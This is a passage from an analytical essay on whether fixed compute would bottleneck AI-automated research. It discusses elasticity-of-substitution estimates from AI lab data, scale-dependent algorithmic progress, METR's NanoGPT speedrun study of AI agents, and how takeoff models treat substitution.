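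The second innovation that depended on scale was the correction of the 2020 advice to increase model size much faster than training data. Following that advice wasted little compute at the scale where researchers had derived it, but by 2023 the correction reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 3.7. All the other innovations together reduced it by a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, or 11.7 halvings. The two innovations that depended on scale account for 10.3 of these, or 88%.

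The figures are very uncertain because the 2023 estimates extrapolate to runs with tens of thousands of times as much compute as the largest in the study. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. But the share that depends on scale stays above half across that range, and it may even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, while other studies cited by Forethought found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute. These estimates don't cover reinforcement learning or scaffolding.

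It matters whether a small experiment underestimates a good method or rejects it. The Transformer was already clearly better than the LSTM in tiny models. If the fitted curves are extended downward, they cross at around 10^13 operations, about a billionth of the 2023 level. Almost any experiment large enough to be useful would have picked the right architecture, though it would have made the Transformer look far less important than it became.

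Other methods might start out worse. For example, a method might need 20% more compute than the standard one in a run of 10^20 operations, but have a relative efficiency that grows in proportion to C^0.05, where C is the compute used. It would break even at about 38 times as much compute, and in a run of 10^26 operations it would need 40% less than the standard method. A researcher who compared the two only at 10^20 operations would discard it. Comparing the slopes of their scaling curves could show that it gains on the standard method, but its relative efficiency improves by only 26% over a 100-fold range of compute, and poor tuning can easily hide an improvement of that size.

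More labor can help here, since careful tuning lets researchers detect smaller differences. Forethought makes a related point about compute, arguing that even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. With more compute, researchers need less skill to recognize a good idea. A laboratory with fixed compute would have to rely more on skill, which automated researchers might provide.

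Efficiency measurements can also miss the value of stability. Gundlach and colleagues note that some normalization layers and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training much more reliable. Such a change would look hardly worth keeping in a small test, because small tests usually succeed without it.

### Would fixed compute redirect research?

If algorithms improve mainly by making better use of growing compute, progress might slow sharply once compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for AI capabilities C, given algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. (C stood for compute in the previous formulas.) The usual one is

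C = A × T

Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling T, at any scale. For the opposite extreme, they propose

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now raise capabilities only while A is below T. Beyond that point, compute is too scarce for them to help, and capabilities stay at T² until compute grows. The numbers in the table are in arbitrary units.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
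|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

From the second row to the third, algorithms become ten times better, but capabilities don't change under the extreme formula. From the third to the fourth, compute grows tenfold and capabilities grow 100-fold, although nobody has invented anything new. The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency, C/T, would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over that last step. Historical estimates of algorithmic progress may include gains of this kind, which would disappear if hardware were fixed.

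Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate how quickly algorithmic efficiency improved between 2017 and 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute followed its historical path, but only about every 13 months if compute stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to the Transformer.

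Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favored large scale, but suggest that the growth of compute may have caused this. Researchers who expected ever larger training runs had good reason to look for algorithms that would benefit from them. They could not have tested algorithms that needed more compute than anyone would have, and had little reason to look for them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might instead find ways to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This would be directed technical change, like the development of energy-saving technology in the US after the oil shocks.

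One figure in the same paper gives the idea some support. The training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to algorithmic progress. Some of the gain may come from using chips better rather than doing fewer calculations, but both help a laboratory with fixed hardware. However, researchers trying to match GPT-2 had two advantages that a laboratory trying to improve a frontier model lacks. They could borrow methods from larger models, and they could check every idea at full size.

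The results of Gundlach and colleagues give less support. Many researchers have worked with small models since 2017, yet the changes to the Transformer they studied saved little compute in small models. Researchers may have missed ideas that would have saved more at that size because they were looking for methods that would scale, or few such ideas may exist. It's impossible to tell which from the history alone, because compute kept growing throughout the period.

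A laboratory in a software explosion would also have its compute fixed at the frontier level of the time, so algorithms that need large scale could still work there. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. It could be more likely if each new level of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful, because researchers who have only just reached that level may have explored few of them.

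### Are near-frontier experiments the bottleneck?

Proponents and skeptics also disagree about which input is scarce. Forethought treats experiments as the scarce input, and better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, such as those that use 1% of the laboratory's compute, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of these it can run.

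Whitfill and Wu express this reply in a formula. The number of near-frontier experiments E depends on research compute K_res, the compute of frontier training runs K_train, and the extrapolation factor x:

E = x × K_res / K_train

Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms leave the ratio K_res/K_train unchanged, because they make experiments and frontier runs more efficient by the same proportion.

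Both claims are correct, because they hold different things fixed. Suppose a frontier run takes 1,000 units of compute and the laboratory has another 1,000 for research, enough for 100 experiments of 10 units each. If algorithms become twice as efficient, an experiment that produces a model of the same capability takes only 5 units, so the laboratory can run 200. Forethought makes this comparison, which holds the capability of the experimental model fixed. But the laboratory will also use the better algorithms in its next frontier run, which still takes 1,000 units and now produces a more capable model. An experiment at 1% of the frontier run's compute still takes 10 units, so the laboratory can run only 100. Whitfill and Wu hold the size of experiments relative to the frontier fixed.

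The right comparison depends on what researchers want to learn. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds often enough, so a more efficient algorithm lets researchers study it in a smaller model, and Forethought's comparison applies. The ranking of optimizers, however, seems to depend on the number of parameters and the amount of text. More efficient algorithms don't make a 1-billion-parameter model behave like a 100-billion-parameter one in this respect, so the formula from Whitfill and Wu fits better.

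Forethought also argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, as the skeptics' reply implies, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly, but algorithmic progress has not slowed.

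Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates of 4- to 5-fold a year for the size of training runs and about 3.3-fold for the total stock of AI chips. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of near-frontier experiments, at a constant x, would have fallen by a factor of about 7 to 60. This estimate is very rough, since the chip figure describes recent years. In the CES formula with σ = 0.7 and equal weights, even a sevenfold fall lowers the ceiling from five times the original pace to 0.7 times, so progress would have had to slow however many researchers the laboratories hired.

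Skeptics could explain the lack of a slowdown by arguing that x may have risen as researchers learned to extrapolate further, though they would then be partly conceding that better methods can replace large experiments. They could also argue that a leading laboratory may have kept its own number of near-frontier experiments steady by buying a larger share of the world's chips, in which case the world total would be the wrong measure.

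The third explanation, which follows from the work of Gundlach and colleagues, is that much of the measured progress may have come from using known algorithms at larger scale. If so, it could have continued even while a shortage of large experiments slowed the discovery of new algorithms. They give the example of a series of modern Transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. The algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a standard Transformer. A steady rate of measured progress is therefore weak evidence that researchers kept finding new ideas at the same rate.

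Another reason the past decade is an imperfect guide is that hardware is fixed in a software explosion. K_train and K_res can then both stay constant, and E can grow only through x. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. Extrapolation would change them only if AI researchers kept getting better at it.

### The cost of checking small experiments

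To rely on small experiments, researchers need to know how often small-scale results hold at full scale, and they can learn this only by running some experiments at that scale. Forethought notes that if a method's advantage changes with compute, researchers have to test it at many scales to learn how it changes. Without a large run, they can't tell whether a trend from small models continues.

Suppose a laboratory has a small test that predicts which of two methods will perform better at frontier scale, and every prediction so far has been right. The table gives the lowest accuracy consistent with that record at 95% confidence, which for n correct predictions is 0.05^(1/n).

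| Correct predictions, with no mistakes | Accuracy is at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Testing each prediction requires a frontier run with the new method and a run with the standard method for comparison, though several predictions can share the same comparison run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs. If the company had used the other 90% to repeat those runs nine times, testing one prediction each time, nine correct predictions would have implied only an accuracy of at least about 72%.

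A laboratory can save compute by testing predictions from very small models on runs at a tenth of frontier scale, which leaves only the last factor of ten unconfirmed. It can also use the frontier models it trains for release anyway. But a release combines many changes, so a good result doesn't show which of them helped, and the laboratory rarely trains a second frontier model without those changes for comparison.

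These checks limit the benefit of a larger x, much as physical tests limit the savings from engineering simulators. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas at a thousandth of frontier scale and needs five full-scale runs to confirm that the tests are reliable. It uses the compute of six frontier runs in total, a 167-fold saving over testing every idea at full scale. Without the five full-scale runs, the saving would be 1,000-fold. Even if the small tests used no compute, those five runs would limit the saving to 200-fold.

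The number of full-scale runs will probably also rise with x, since longer extrapolations are less reliable. Suppose the laboratory needs two full-scale runs at x = 100, ten at x = 1,000 and fifty at x = 10,000. Testing 1,000 ideas then takes the compute of 12, 11 and about 50 frontier runs respectively. In this example, working at a ten-thousandth of frontier scale takes more compute in total than working at a hundredth, so the best x may be smaller than the largest one that researchers can make work.

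Automated researchers could reduce the number of full-scale runs needed by developing better theories, using more careful statistics and studying past runs more closely. They would still need some full-scale runs for methods unlike any the laboratory has tried, because a good record at predicting the effects of learning rates is weak evidence that predictions about a new architecture will be right. If each new kind of method needed ten full-scale runs and the laboratory had enough compute for five a year, it could establish reliable small tests for one new kind every two years, no matter how many ideas its researchers had.

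Fixed hardware would make part of this problem easier. While compute was growing 4- to 5-fold a year, researchers who had confirmed a small test against frontier runs soon needed it to predict results at a larger scale. With fixed hardware, the largest runs would stay about the same size, so a laboratory could build up evidence at that scale from year to year. Its small tests would become more reliable for familiar kinds of methods, and it would need full-scale runs mainly for unfamiliar ones.

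## What do data from AI labs show about substitution?

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, so labs' choices over that decade should indicate how easily they substitute one for the other. Whitfill and Wu used those choices to make the first direct estimates of σ for AI research. They obtained 2.58 when they treated compute as the second input alongside labor, and about zero when they used near-frontier experiments instead. With equal weights on the two inputs and fixed hardware, 900 times the labor would make research almost 300 times as fast under the first estimate and no faster under the second.

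### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu collected annual data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. (Those years add up to 25 observations, but the main regressions have 27.) For each laboratory and year they estimated research compute K_res, headcount H, the average wage w, and the price r of a unit of compute. If laboratories do their research as cheaply as possible and the CES formula holds, then

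ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

The regression gives each laboratory its own constant, so it compares different years at the same laboratory. The slope, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute raises compute per researcher about 380-fold and spending on compute relative to wages 38-fold.

This rise in spending is the main objection to the idea that compute and labor are complements. If σ were below 1, compute's share of the budget would have shrunk as compute got cheaper, but labs spent a growing share on it.

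Skeptics can reply that if research needs near-frontier experiments, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, r × K_train/x, rather than the price of compute. Suppose compute gets 30% cheaper in a year while frontier training runs grow 4.5-fold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier scale then costs about three times as much as the year before. On this view, labs spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was becoming more expensive, as firms do when inputs are complements.

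Putting near-frontier experiments into the CES function in place of compute adds one term to the regression:

ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln K_train

When Whitfill and Wu add training compute to the regression, they get a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but zero is well within the margin of error. They point out that σ should not have changed if compute were the right input. The change counts against the first estimate but doesn't make the second one right, because adding a variable can increase the error in a regression that is wrong for other reasons.

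### The missing data on experiments

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they estimated it from a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every lab in every year, and they call the result their coarsest variable.

The assumption undermines the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. We can then replace K_res with K_train/3, and since K_train is already on the right-hand side, it cancels out of the estimate of σ. This is equivalent to regressing headcount on relative prices and training compute. σ is then the percentage by which headcount falls when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, holding training compute fixed.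 The result of −0.10 therefore shows only that headcount did not fall, and provides no information about how many experiments the labs ran.

Headcount might have held up for reasons unrelated to research. The figures come from PitchBook, a financial data company, and include operations and product staff. If OpenAI hired salespeople after ChatGPT became popular, the regression would count them as researchers whom the company could not replace with experiments.

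The ratio of one-third may also be far too low. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. That would mean the company used about nine times as much compute for other R&D as for final training, a ratio 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. The proportions were broadly similar at MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of openly released models.

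Changes in the ratio over time would affect the estimates of σ. For example, if research compute grew faster than training compute, the first regression understates σ. If the ratio is instead wrong by the same factor every year, the error changes only the constant and leaves both estimates of σ the same. The Epoch AI estimates can't show whether the ratio changed because they describe single years, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no data on how R&D spending changed over time.

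### How sturdy are the two estimates?

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
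| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results with different compute prices as "qualitatively similar", but 0.89 is below 1, so compute and labor become complements in the first regression too. The data from 2020 onward can't rule out a σ of 1, or even the manufacturing figure of 0.7. The standard errors are probably too small, because the usual method of calculating them is unreliable with only four firms. When they allowed for errors in the underlying data, the standard error of the main estimate rose from 0.34 to 0.66.

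The last row addresses the possibility that something else raised both wages and compute per researcher. For instance, better software might let each researcher use more chips and so be worth a higher salary. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price changes they could predict from general wages for skilled workers in the area, which AI laboratories barely influence. The results hardly changed.

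A larger problem remains. The regression assumes that the weight on compute in the CES function stayed constant, but laboratories learned during these years how much they could gain from scale. If the true σ was 0.7, a tenfold fall in the price of compute would have raised compute per researcher only 5-fold. The remaining factor of 76 in the 380-fold rise could have come from laboratories deciding, after the papers on scaling laws, that compute was more useful than they had thought. As with national data on capital and labor, the same figures fit either a high σ or a low σ combined with a change in technology.

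In a note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the researchers behind these estimates and the later survey, write that the evidence for any proposed bottleneck, including experiments, is not "overwhelming", and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Which horizon do the estimates describe?

The regressions mix short-run and long-run responses. They relate each year's inputs to the same year's prices, which would normally capture quick adjustments. But the price of compute fell for a decade, and laboratories could plan for this. DeepMind's 11 years of data therefore include much of what it did to reorganize its research around cheaper compute, as well as new methods invented during that time. The few years of data from Anthropic and DeepSeek can include much less of this.

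The estimate for 2020 onward is lower than the one for the full period, as one would expect if σ rises with the time labs have to adjust. But the difference of 1.1 is small compared with the uncertainty, and large changes in the industry after 2020 could also explain it. To separate short-run from long-run substitution, Whitfill and Wu would have needed to track responses to individual price changes, as Boehm and colleagues did with tariffs.

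If the estimate of 2.58 is right, it is probably closer to a long-run figure, which would help the case for a fast takeoff. However, these laboratories were learning to use more compute per researcher, and none had to cope with a large fall in it, which is the change that matters in a software explosion. In a CES function σ is the same in both directions, but in practice a company may find it easier to use extra chips than to manage without them.

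### What can compute shares reveal?

More recent data show labs using more cognitive labor from AI systems. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July 9, 2026 announcement of a new family of models, reports the figure that Cunningham and colleagues quote, a 100-fold rise over six months in coding inference's share of research compute. Internal token use by AI agents grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautioned that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

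Since a share can't exceed 100%, coding inference must have started at 1% of research compute or less. If it grew from 0.01% to 1%, the change hardly affected experiments. If it grew from 0.3% to 30%, OpenAI gave up a large part of its other research compute to run AI coders.

To see what such a shift might imply about σ, suppose a laboratory spends 30 on people and 70 on compute, and coding inference rises from 0.1 to 10 of that 70. Spending on cognitive labor, human and AI together, rises from 30.1 to 40, while spending on experiments falls from 69.9 to 60. In a CES function, the ratio of labor spending to experiment spending is proportional to the relative price of labor raised to the power 1 − σ. If AI had halved that relative price, σ would be about 1.6, and if AI had cut it tenfold, σ would be about 1.2.

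Such a shift would suggest that labor and experiments are substitutes, but only if the money came out of the budget for experiments. If the laboratory had instead paid for the inference by cutting its payroll, AI would have replaced people but no experiments, cognitive labor's share of total spending would have stayed the same, and σ would be 1. OpenAI's announcement includes neither its payroll nor the quality-adjusted price of AI labor. Spending could also jump because AI coders had become good enough to be worth using.

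Even exact budget shares for a single year would not be enough to estimate σ. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, if a laboratory minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. A laboratory that spends a third of its budget on labor therefore gets 0.33% more research effort from 1% more labor, whatever σ is. The value of σ affects this gain only once labor becomes more plentiful. After a tenfold increase in labor with compute fixed, another 1% of labor adds 0.16% to research effort if σ is 0.7, still 0.33% if σ is 1, and 0.67% if σ is 2.58.

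### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) measured directly how much progress AI agents make as they spend more on thinking and experiments. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

Two leading contestants estimated they had spent about 142 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for other contributions and estimated that each 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500. The cost seemed to stay roughly the same as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although contestants said the remaining ideas were getting harder to find.

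The researchers then let six AI models work on the March 2026 record, each with 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR retested it. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people would have achieved the same speedup as the agent. This was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Above those budgets, people would have achieved a larger speedup for the same money.

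The better agents kept improving past their horizons. Each doubling of spending added a roughly similar speedup into the thousands of dollars, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 added only about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If people needed to spend $10,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if they needed only $1,000, it would be $120.

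Newer models may already do better. OpenAI reports that on its own NanoGPT evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 2.7% and the largest GPT-5.6 model scored 9.7%. This evaluation is not directly comparable with METR's, and it may be quite noisy, since a smaller GPT-5.6 model scored higher, at 14.5%.

Compute made up a much larger share of costs for agents than for people. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contestants had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for 25 records between them. If the other records took as long as the six they discussed, compute was about 7% of their total cost at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Thinking was cheaper for the agents, so this difference is what one would expect if σ were below 1. But METR thinks the agents used compute inefficiently because they had constant access to so many processors. The agents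 were not trying to minimize costs, so the comparison is weak evidence about σ.

### Picking the low apples

METR explains the agents' diminishing returns with a model by two of its researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the fraction λ that hang low. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples within reach, then

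apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Suppose an agent can reach a fifth of the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1 per $1,000, the shares of apples picked are as follows.

| Spending | People alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 13% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 17% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 20% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 20% |

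The agent is ahead until spending reaches a little under $2,000, its expenditure horizon. Running a second copy after that would achieve almost nothing, because the easy gains are gone. A more capable model, with a higher λ, would bring another burst of progress. Over many model generations, these bursts could look like steady growth.

Cunningham and Shetty's model contains no experiments, and they say they leave out the compute bottleneck, but the model still produces a curve that flattens as labor increases. A laboratory whose automated researchers stopped making progress might therefore blame a shortage of compute when the cause was that all of its agents had the same limited abilities. More compute would help if there were a shortage, but overcoming the agents' shared limits would take better agents.

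On NanoGPT, the agents' limited ability seems the better explanation. They had plenty of processors, yet GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions that were mostly combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he thought some of them were good. The study therefore gives little support to the compute-bottleneck objection, but it doesn't refute it. METR never varied compute and thinking separately, and the contest is very unlike research that depends on near-frontier experiments, since one training run takes less than two minutes and costs about 50 cents at $2.50 per processor-hour.

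### Asking researchers

Researchers' views of the bottleneck depend on the kind of work they do. One NanoGPT contestant told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Contestants often worked on a single processor and used a full set of eight only for their final tests. Sholto Douglas, by contrast, guessed that ten times the compute would make work on Google's Gemini models five times faster, which suggests that compute was a major constraint there. Both could be right, since a Gemini experiment may cost millions of times as much as a NanoGPT run.

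A single guess like Douglas's can't determine σ. The earlier calculation assumed a σ of 1, in which case his guess implies a compute weight of 0.7, and 900 times the labor makes research about eight times as fast. But a σ of 0.7 with a compute weight of 0.79 fits his guess equally well, and the same increase in labor would then make research only 1.7 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The last answer would show how much duplicated work or other inefficiencies of scale slow progress, which would help distinguish their effect from a shortage of one input in the first two answers. The next table gives the pace of research that managers should expect if only labor increases, assuming equal weights and no such inefficiencies.

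| σ | Twice the labor | Ten times | 900 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | about 300 |

Managers could probably tell whether σ is close to zero, because doubling the staff would then achieve almost nothing. They could hardly tell a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1, because they would have to know whether doubling the staff would speed up progress by 38% or 41%. Asking about a tenfold increase in staff would separate these cases better, but no manager has experienced one.

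### Experiments that could settle it

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that further analysis of existing data would add little and that the debate needed experiments. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they produced. They also proposed testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. They acknowledged that only a few organizations could afford such experiments at frontier scale.

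Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing labor as well as compute, using AI labor because extra human researchers are expensive. On a problem like the NanoGPT speedrun, one could give agents $1,000 or $10,000 for thinking and $1,000 or $10,000 for experiments. Ten runs of each of the four combinations would cost $440,000. If ten times the thinking multiplied progress by the same factor at both experiment budgets, σ would be 1. If the factor were larger at the higher experiment budget, σ would be below 1, and if it were smaller, σ would be above 1.

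No AI lab appears to have published such a trial or survey. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomized budgets and manager surveys among the data they wanted from AI companies, and they planned to run field experiments inside labs. METR's study comes closest, since it tracked what agents achieved with each dollar, but it did not assign compute and thinking at random.

A trial of a few weeks would also measure only the short run. A team that expects its normal compute budget back next month has little reason to redesign its methods, much as Japanese carmakers had little reason to redesign their cars after the 2011 earthquake. To measure the long run, a lab would have to keep some teams short of compute for a year or more and see whether they caught up with the others. It would also have to stop these teams from copying what the better-equipped teams had learned, because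 a lab whose total compute is fixed has no better-equipped team to copy from.

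## How do takeoff models represent substitution that changes over time?

Since nobody has measured long-run substitution in AI research, forecasters must make assumptions about it. Takeoff models simulate how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the research. Most of them use one value of ρ throughout, so they can account for reorganization only indirectly, when a forecaster chooses a higher ρ because they expect laboratories to adapt eventually.

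The table compares the main models. Tom Davidson published his compute-centric model in 2023, and Epoch AI's GATE takes a similar approach. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *AI Futures Model* in 2025.

| Model | Inputs it combines | Substitution | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) and GATE | Many R&D tasks, with experiment compute | Automation moves tasks from people to AI | The share of automated tasks |
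| Eth and Davidson | Cognitive labor and fixed compute | ρ = 0 | Not ρ |
| Forethought's simulations | Cognitive labor and fixed compute | ρ = 0 | Returns to research, which fall near a limit |
| Forethought's note on bottlenecks | Cognitive labor and fixed compute | ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0 | ρ in the argument, but not in the calculations |
| Whitfill and Wu | Cognitive labor, with compute or near-frontier experiments | σ of 2.58 (ρ = 0.61) or about zero | Not ρ |
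| AI Futures Project | Coding labor and experiment compute, multiplied by research taste | ρ about −0.155 | Research taste |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People, AI capabilities, experiment compute and inference compute | No fixed ρ | Every elasticity |

### Automating tasks

Davidson's 2023 model (online as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*) and GATE both divide AI research into many tasks. They forecast how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) must increase to go from automating 20% of the tasks to all of them.

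In such a model, AI can become a better substitute for people even if ρ never changes. The AI Futures Model, for example, combines coding tasks with a ρ of −2, so a few slow tasks can hold up all the others. If AI does half of the tasks instantly and people move to the other half, coding output rises 2.8-fold, and if AI does 90% of them, it rises 32-fold.

These models represent one kind of adjustment in detail, the replacement of people by AI. Redesigning experiments is a separate kind of adjustment, because automating a task changes who does it but not how much compute an experiment needs.

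Values of ρ from different models are also hard to compare, because they can describe different pairs of inputs. In a July note on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used a CES function to combine coding with other research work, and tested a range of values for ρ because nobody knows the right one. A low ρ in that function would mean that faster coding helps little unless the other work speeds up too, but it would not describe substitution between compute and other inputs.

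Models also differ in how they treat workers who duplicate each other's efforts. The AI Futures Model takes roughly the square root of coding labor before combining it with compute, so 900 times the labor counts as 30 times. With equal weights and ρ = −0.155, this makes research 4.4 times as fast, compared with 13 times as fast without the square root. Reducing ρ to −0.4 instead would lower the pace by about as much.

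### What a fixed ρ of zero assumes

Davidson and Houlden, who built Forethought's simulations, set ρ to 0, but their median estimate for the first jump in research speed is lower than the Cobb-Douglas formula gives. Their 900-fold increase in labor is equivalent to about a 231-fold increase after a deduction for duplicated work, and the formula converts that to a speedup of about 15. They used a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

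With equal weights, an eightfold speedup from 231 times the labor would correspond to a ρ of about −0.18. After that first jump, however, further labor raises research effort as it would at ρ = 0. The simulations are therefore a little like a laboratory that is short of compute at first and later overcomes the shortage, although Davidson and Houlden don't present them that way. The pace never makes up for the missing part of the first jump.

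The value of ρ can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. At the median parameters, each doubling of software at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. But returns to research fall with every doubling, so progress speeds up only for about the first sixth of the doublings between the starting point and software's assumed limit, and then slows down. If ρ were −0.2 and the other parameters stayed the same, 1% more labor would add only 0.25% to research effort after the first jump, instead of 0.5%. Even the early doublings would then each take about 7% longer than the last. Forethought argues that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results early in an explosion, which is roughly right for the early speed of research but not necessarily for whether progress speeds up.

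Davidson wrote in the note on bottlenecks that the ρ of 0 he and Eth had used was probably a bit too high. He gave a 10 to 40% chance of a large software explosion, which he defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. His case for a ρ near zero depends partly on AI researchers reorganizing their work within days or weeks. If they could, a modeler would lose little accuracy by using the long-run value from the start, but if they needed two years, that value would not apply for most of the period being modeled.

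### When an explosion is possible

Whitfill and Wu work out what σ implies for an explosion. Algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F is research effort, a CES function of research compute K and cognitive labor L, and θ is a constant. φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and when φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find. λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. Once AI does the research, L grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

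If σ is below 1, extra labor eventually adds nothing to F, so only A^φ can keep progress accelerating. If σ is 1, F grows with L^(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to L. The last column of the table uses the starting parameters of Davidson and Houlden's median case (φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and equal weights) and leaves out the later fall in returns.

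| σ | Condition for an explosion | Left side in the median case |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75, no explosion |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 1.05, explosion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35, explosion |

Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help. They conclude that an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1.

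These conditions describe the limit as labor grows indefinitely, and progress can accelerate for a very long time before then if σ is slightly below 1. With the same fixed parameters, progress accelerates as long as 1% more labor adds at least 0.42% to research effort. With equal starting weights, the acceleration lasts until labor has grown 2.3-fold if ρ is −0.4, 29-fold if it is −0.1, and about 400 trillion-fold if it is −0.01. When ρ is −0.01, σ is 0.99, so the formal condition rules out an explosion, but software would probably reach its physical limits long before compute became a bottleneck.

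When a laboratory reorganizes, labor can keep adding to research effort as the workforce grows if σ rises quickly enough, even if σ never reaches 1.

### Research taste as a separate multiplier

The AI Futures Model separates the number of experiments a laboratory can run from how much it learns from them:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is a CES function of coding labor and experiment compute, with a median ρ of about −0.155 (σ = 0.87) in the 2025 version. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Taste multiplies the whole CES function, so compute doesn't limit its effect. A lab whose throughput has reached its ceiling can still double its progress by doubling its taste.

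The value of −0.155 rests on little data. The forecasters estimated the throughput parameters from guesses about how research would go in unusual situations, such as a tenfold change in compute or unlimited coding labor. For unlimited coding labor, their 90% range for research speed is 2 to 201 times the normal pace. If the weights were equal, a limit of 2 would imply a ρ of −1, and a limit of 201 would imply a ρ of −0.13.

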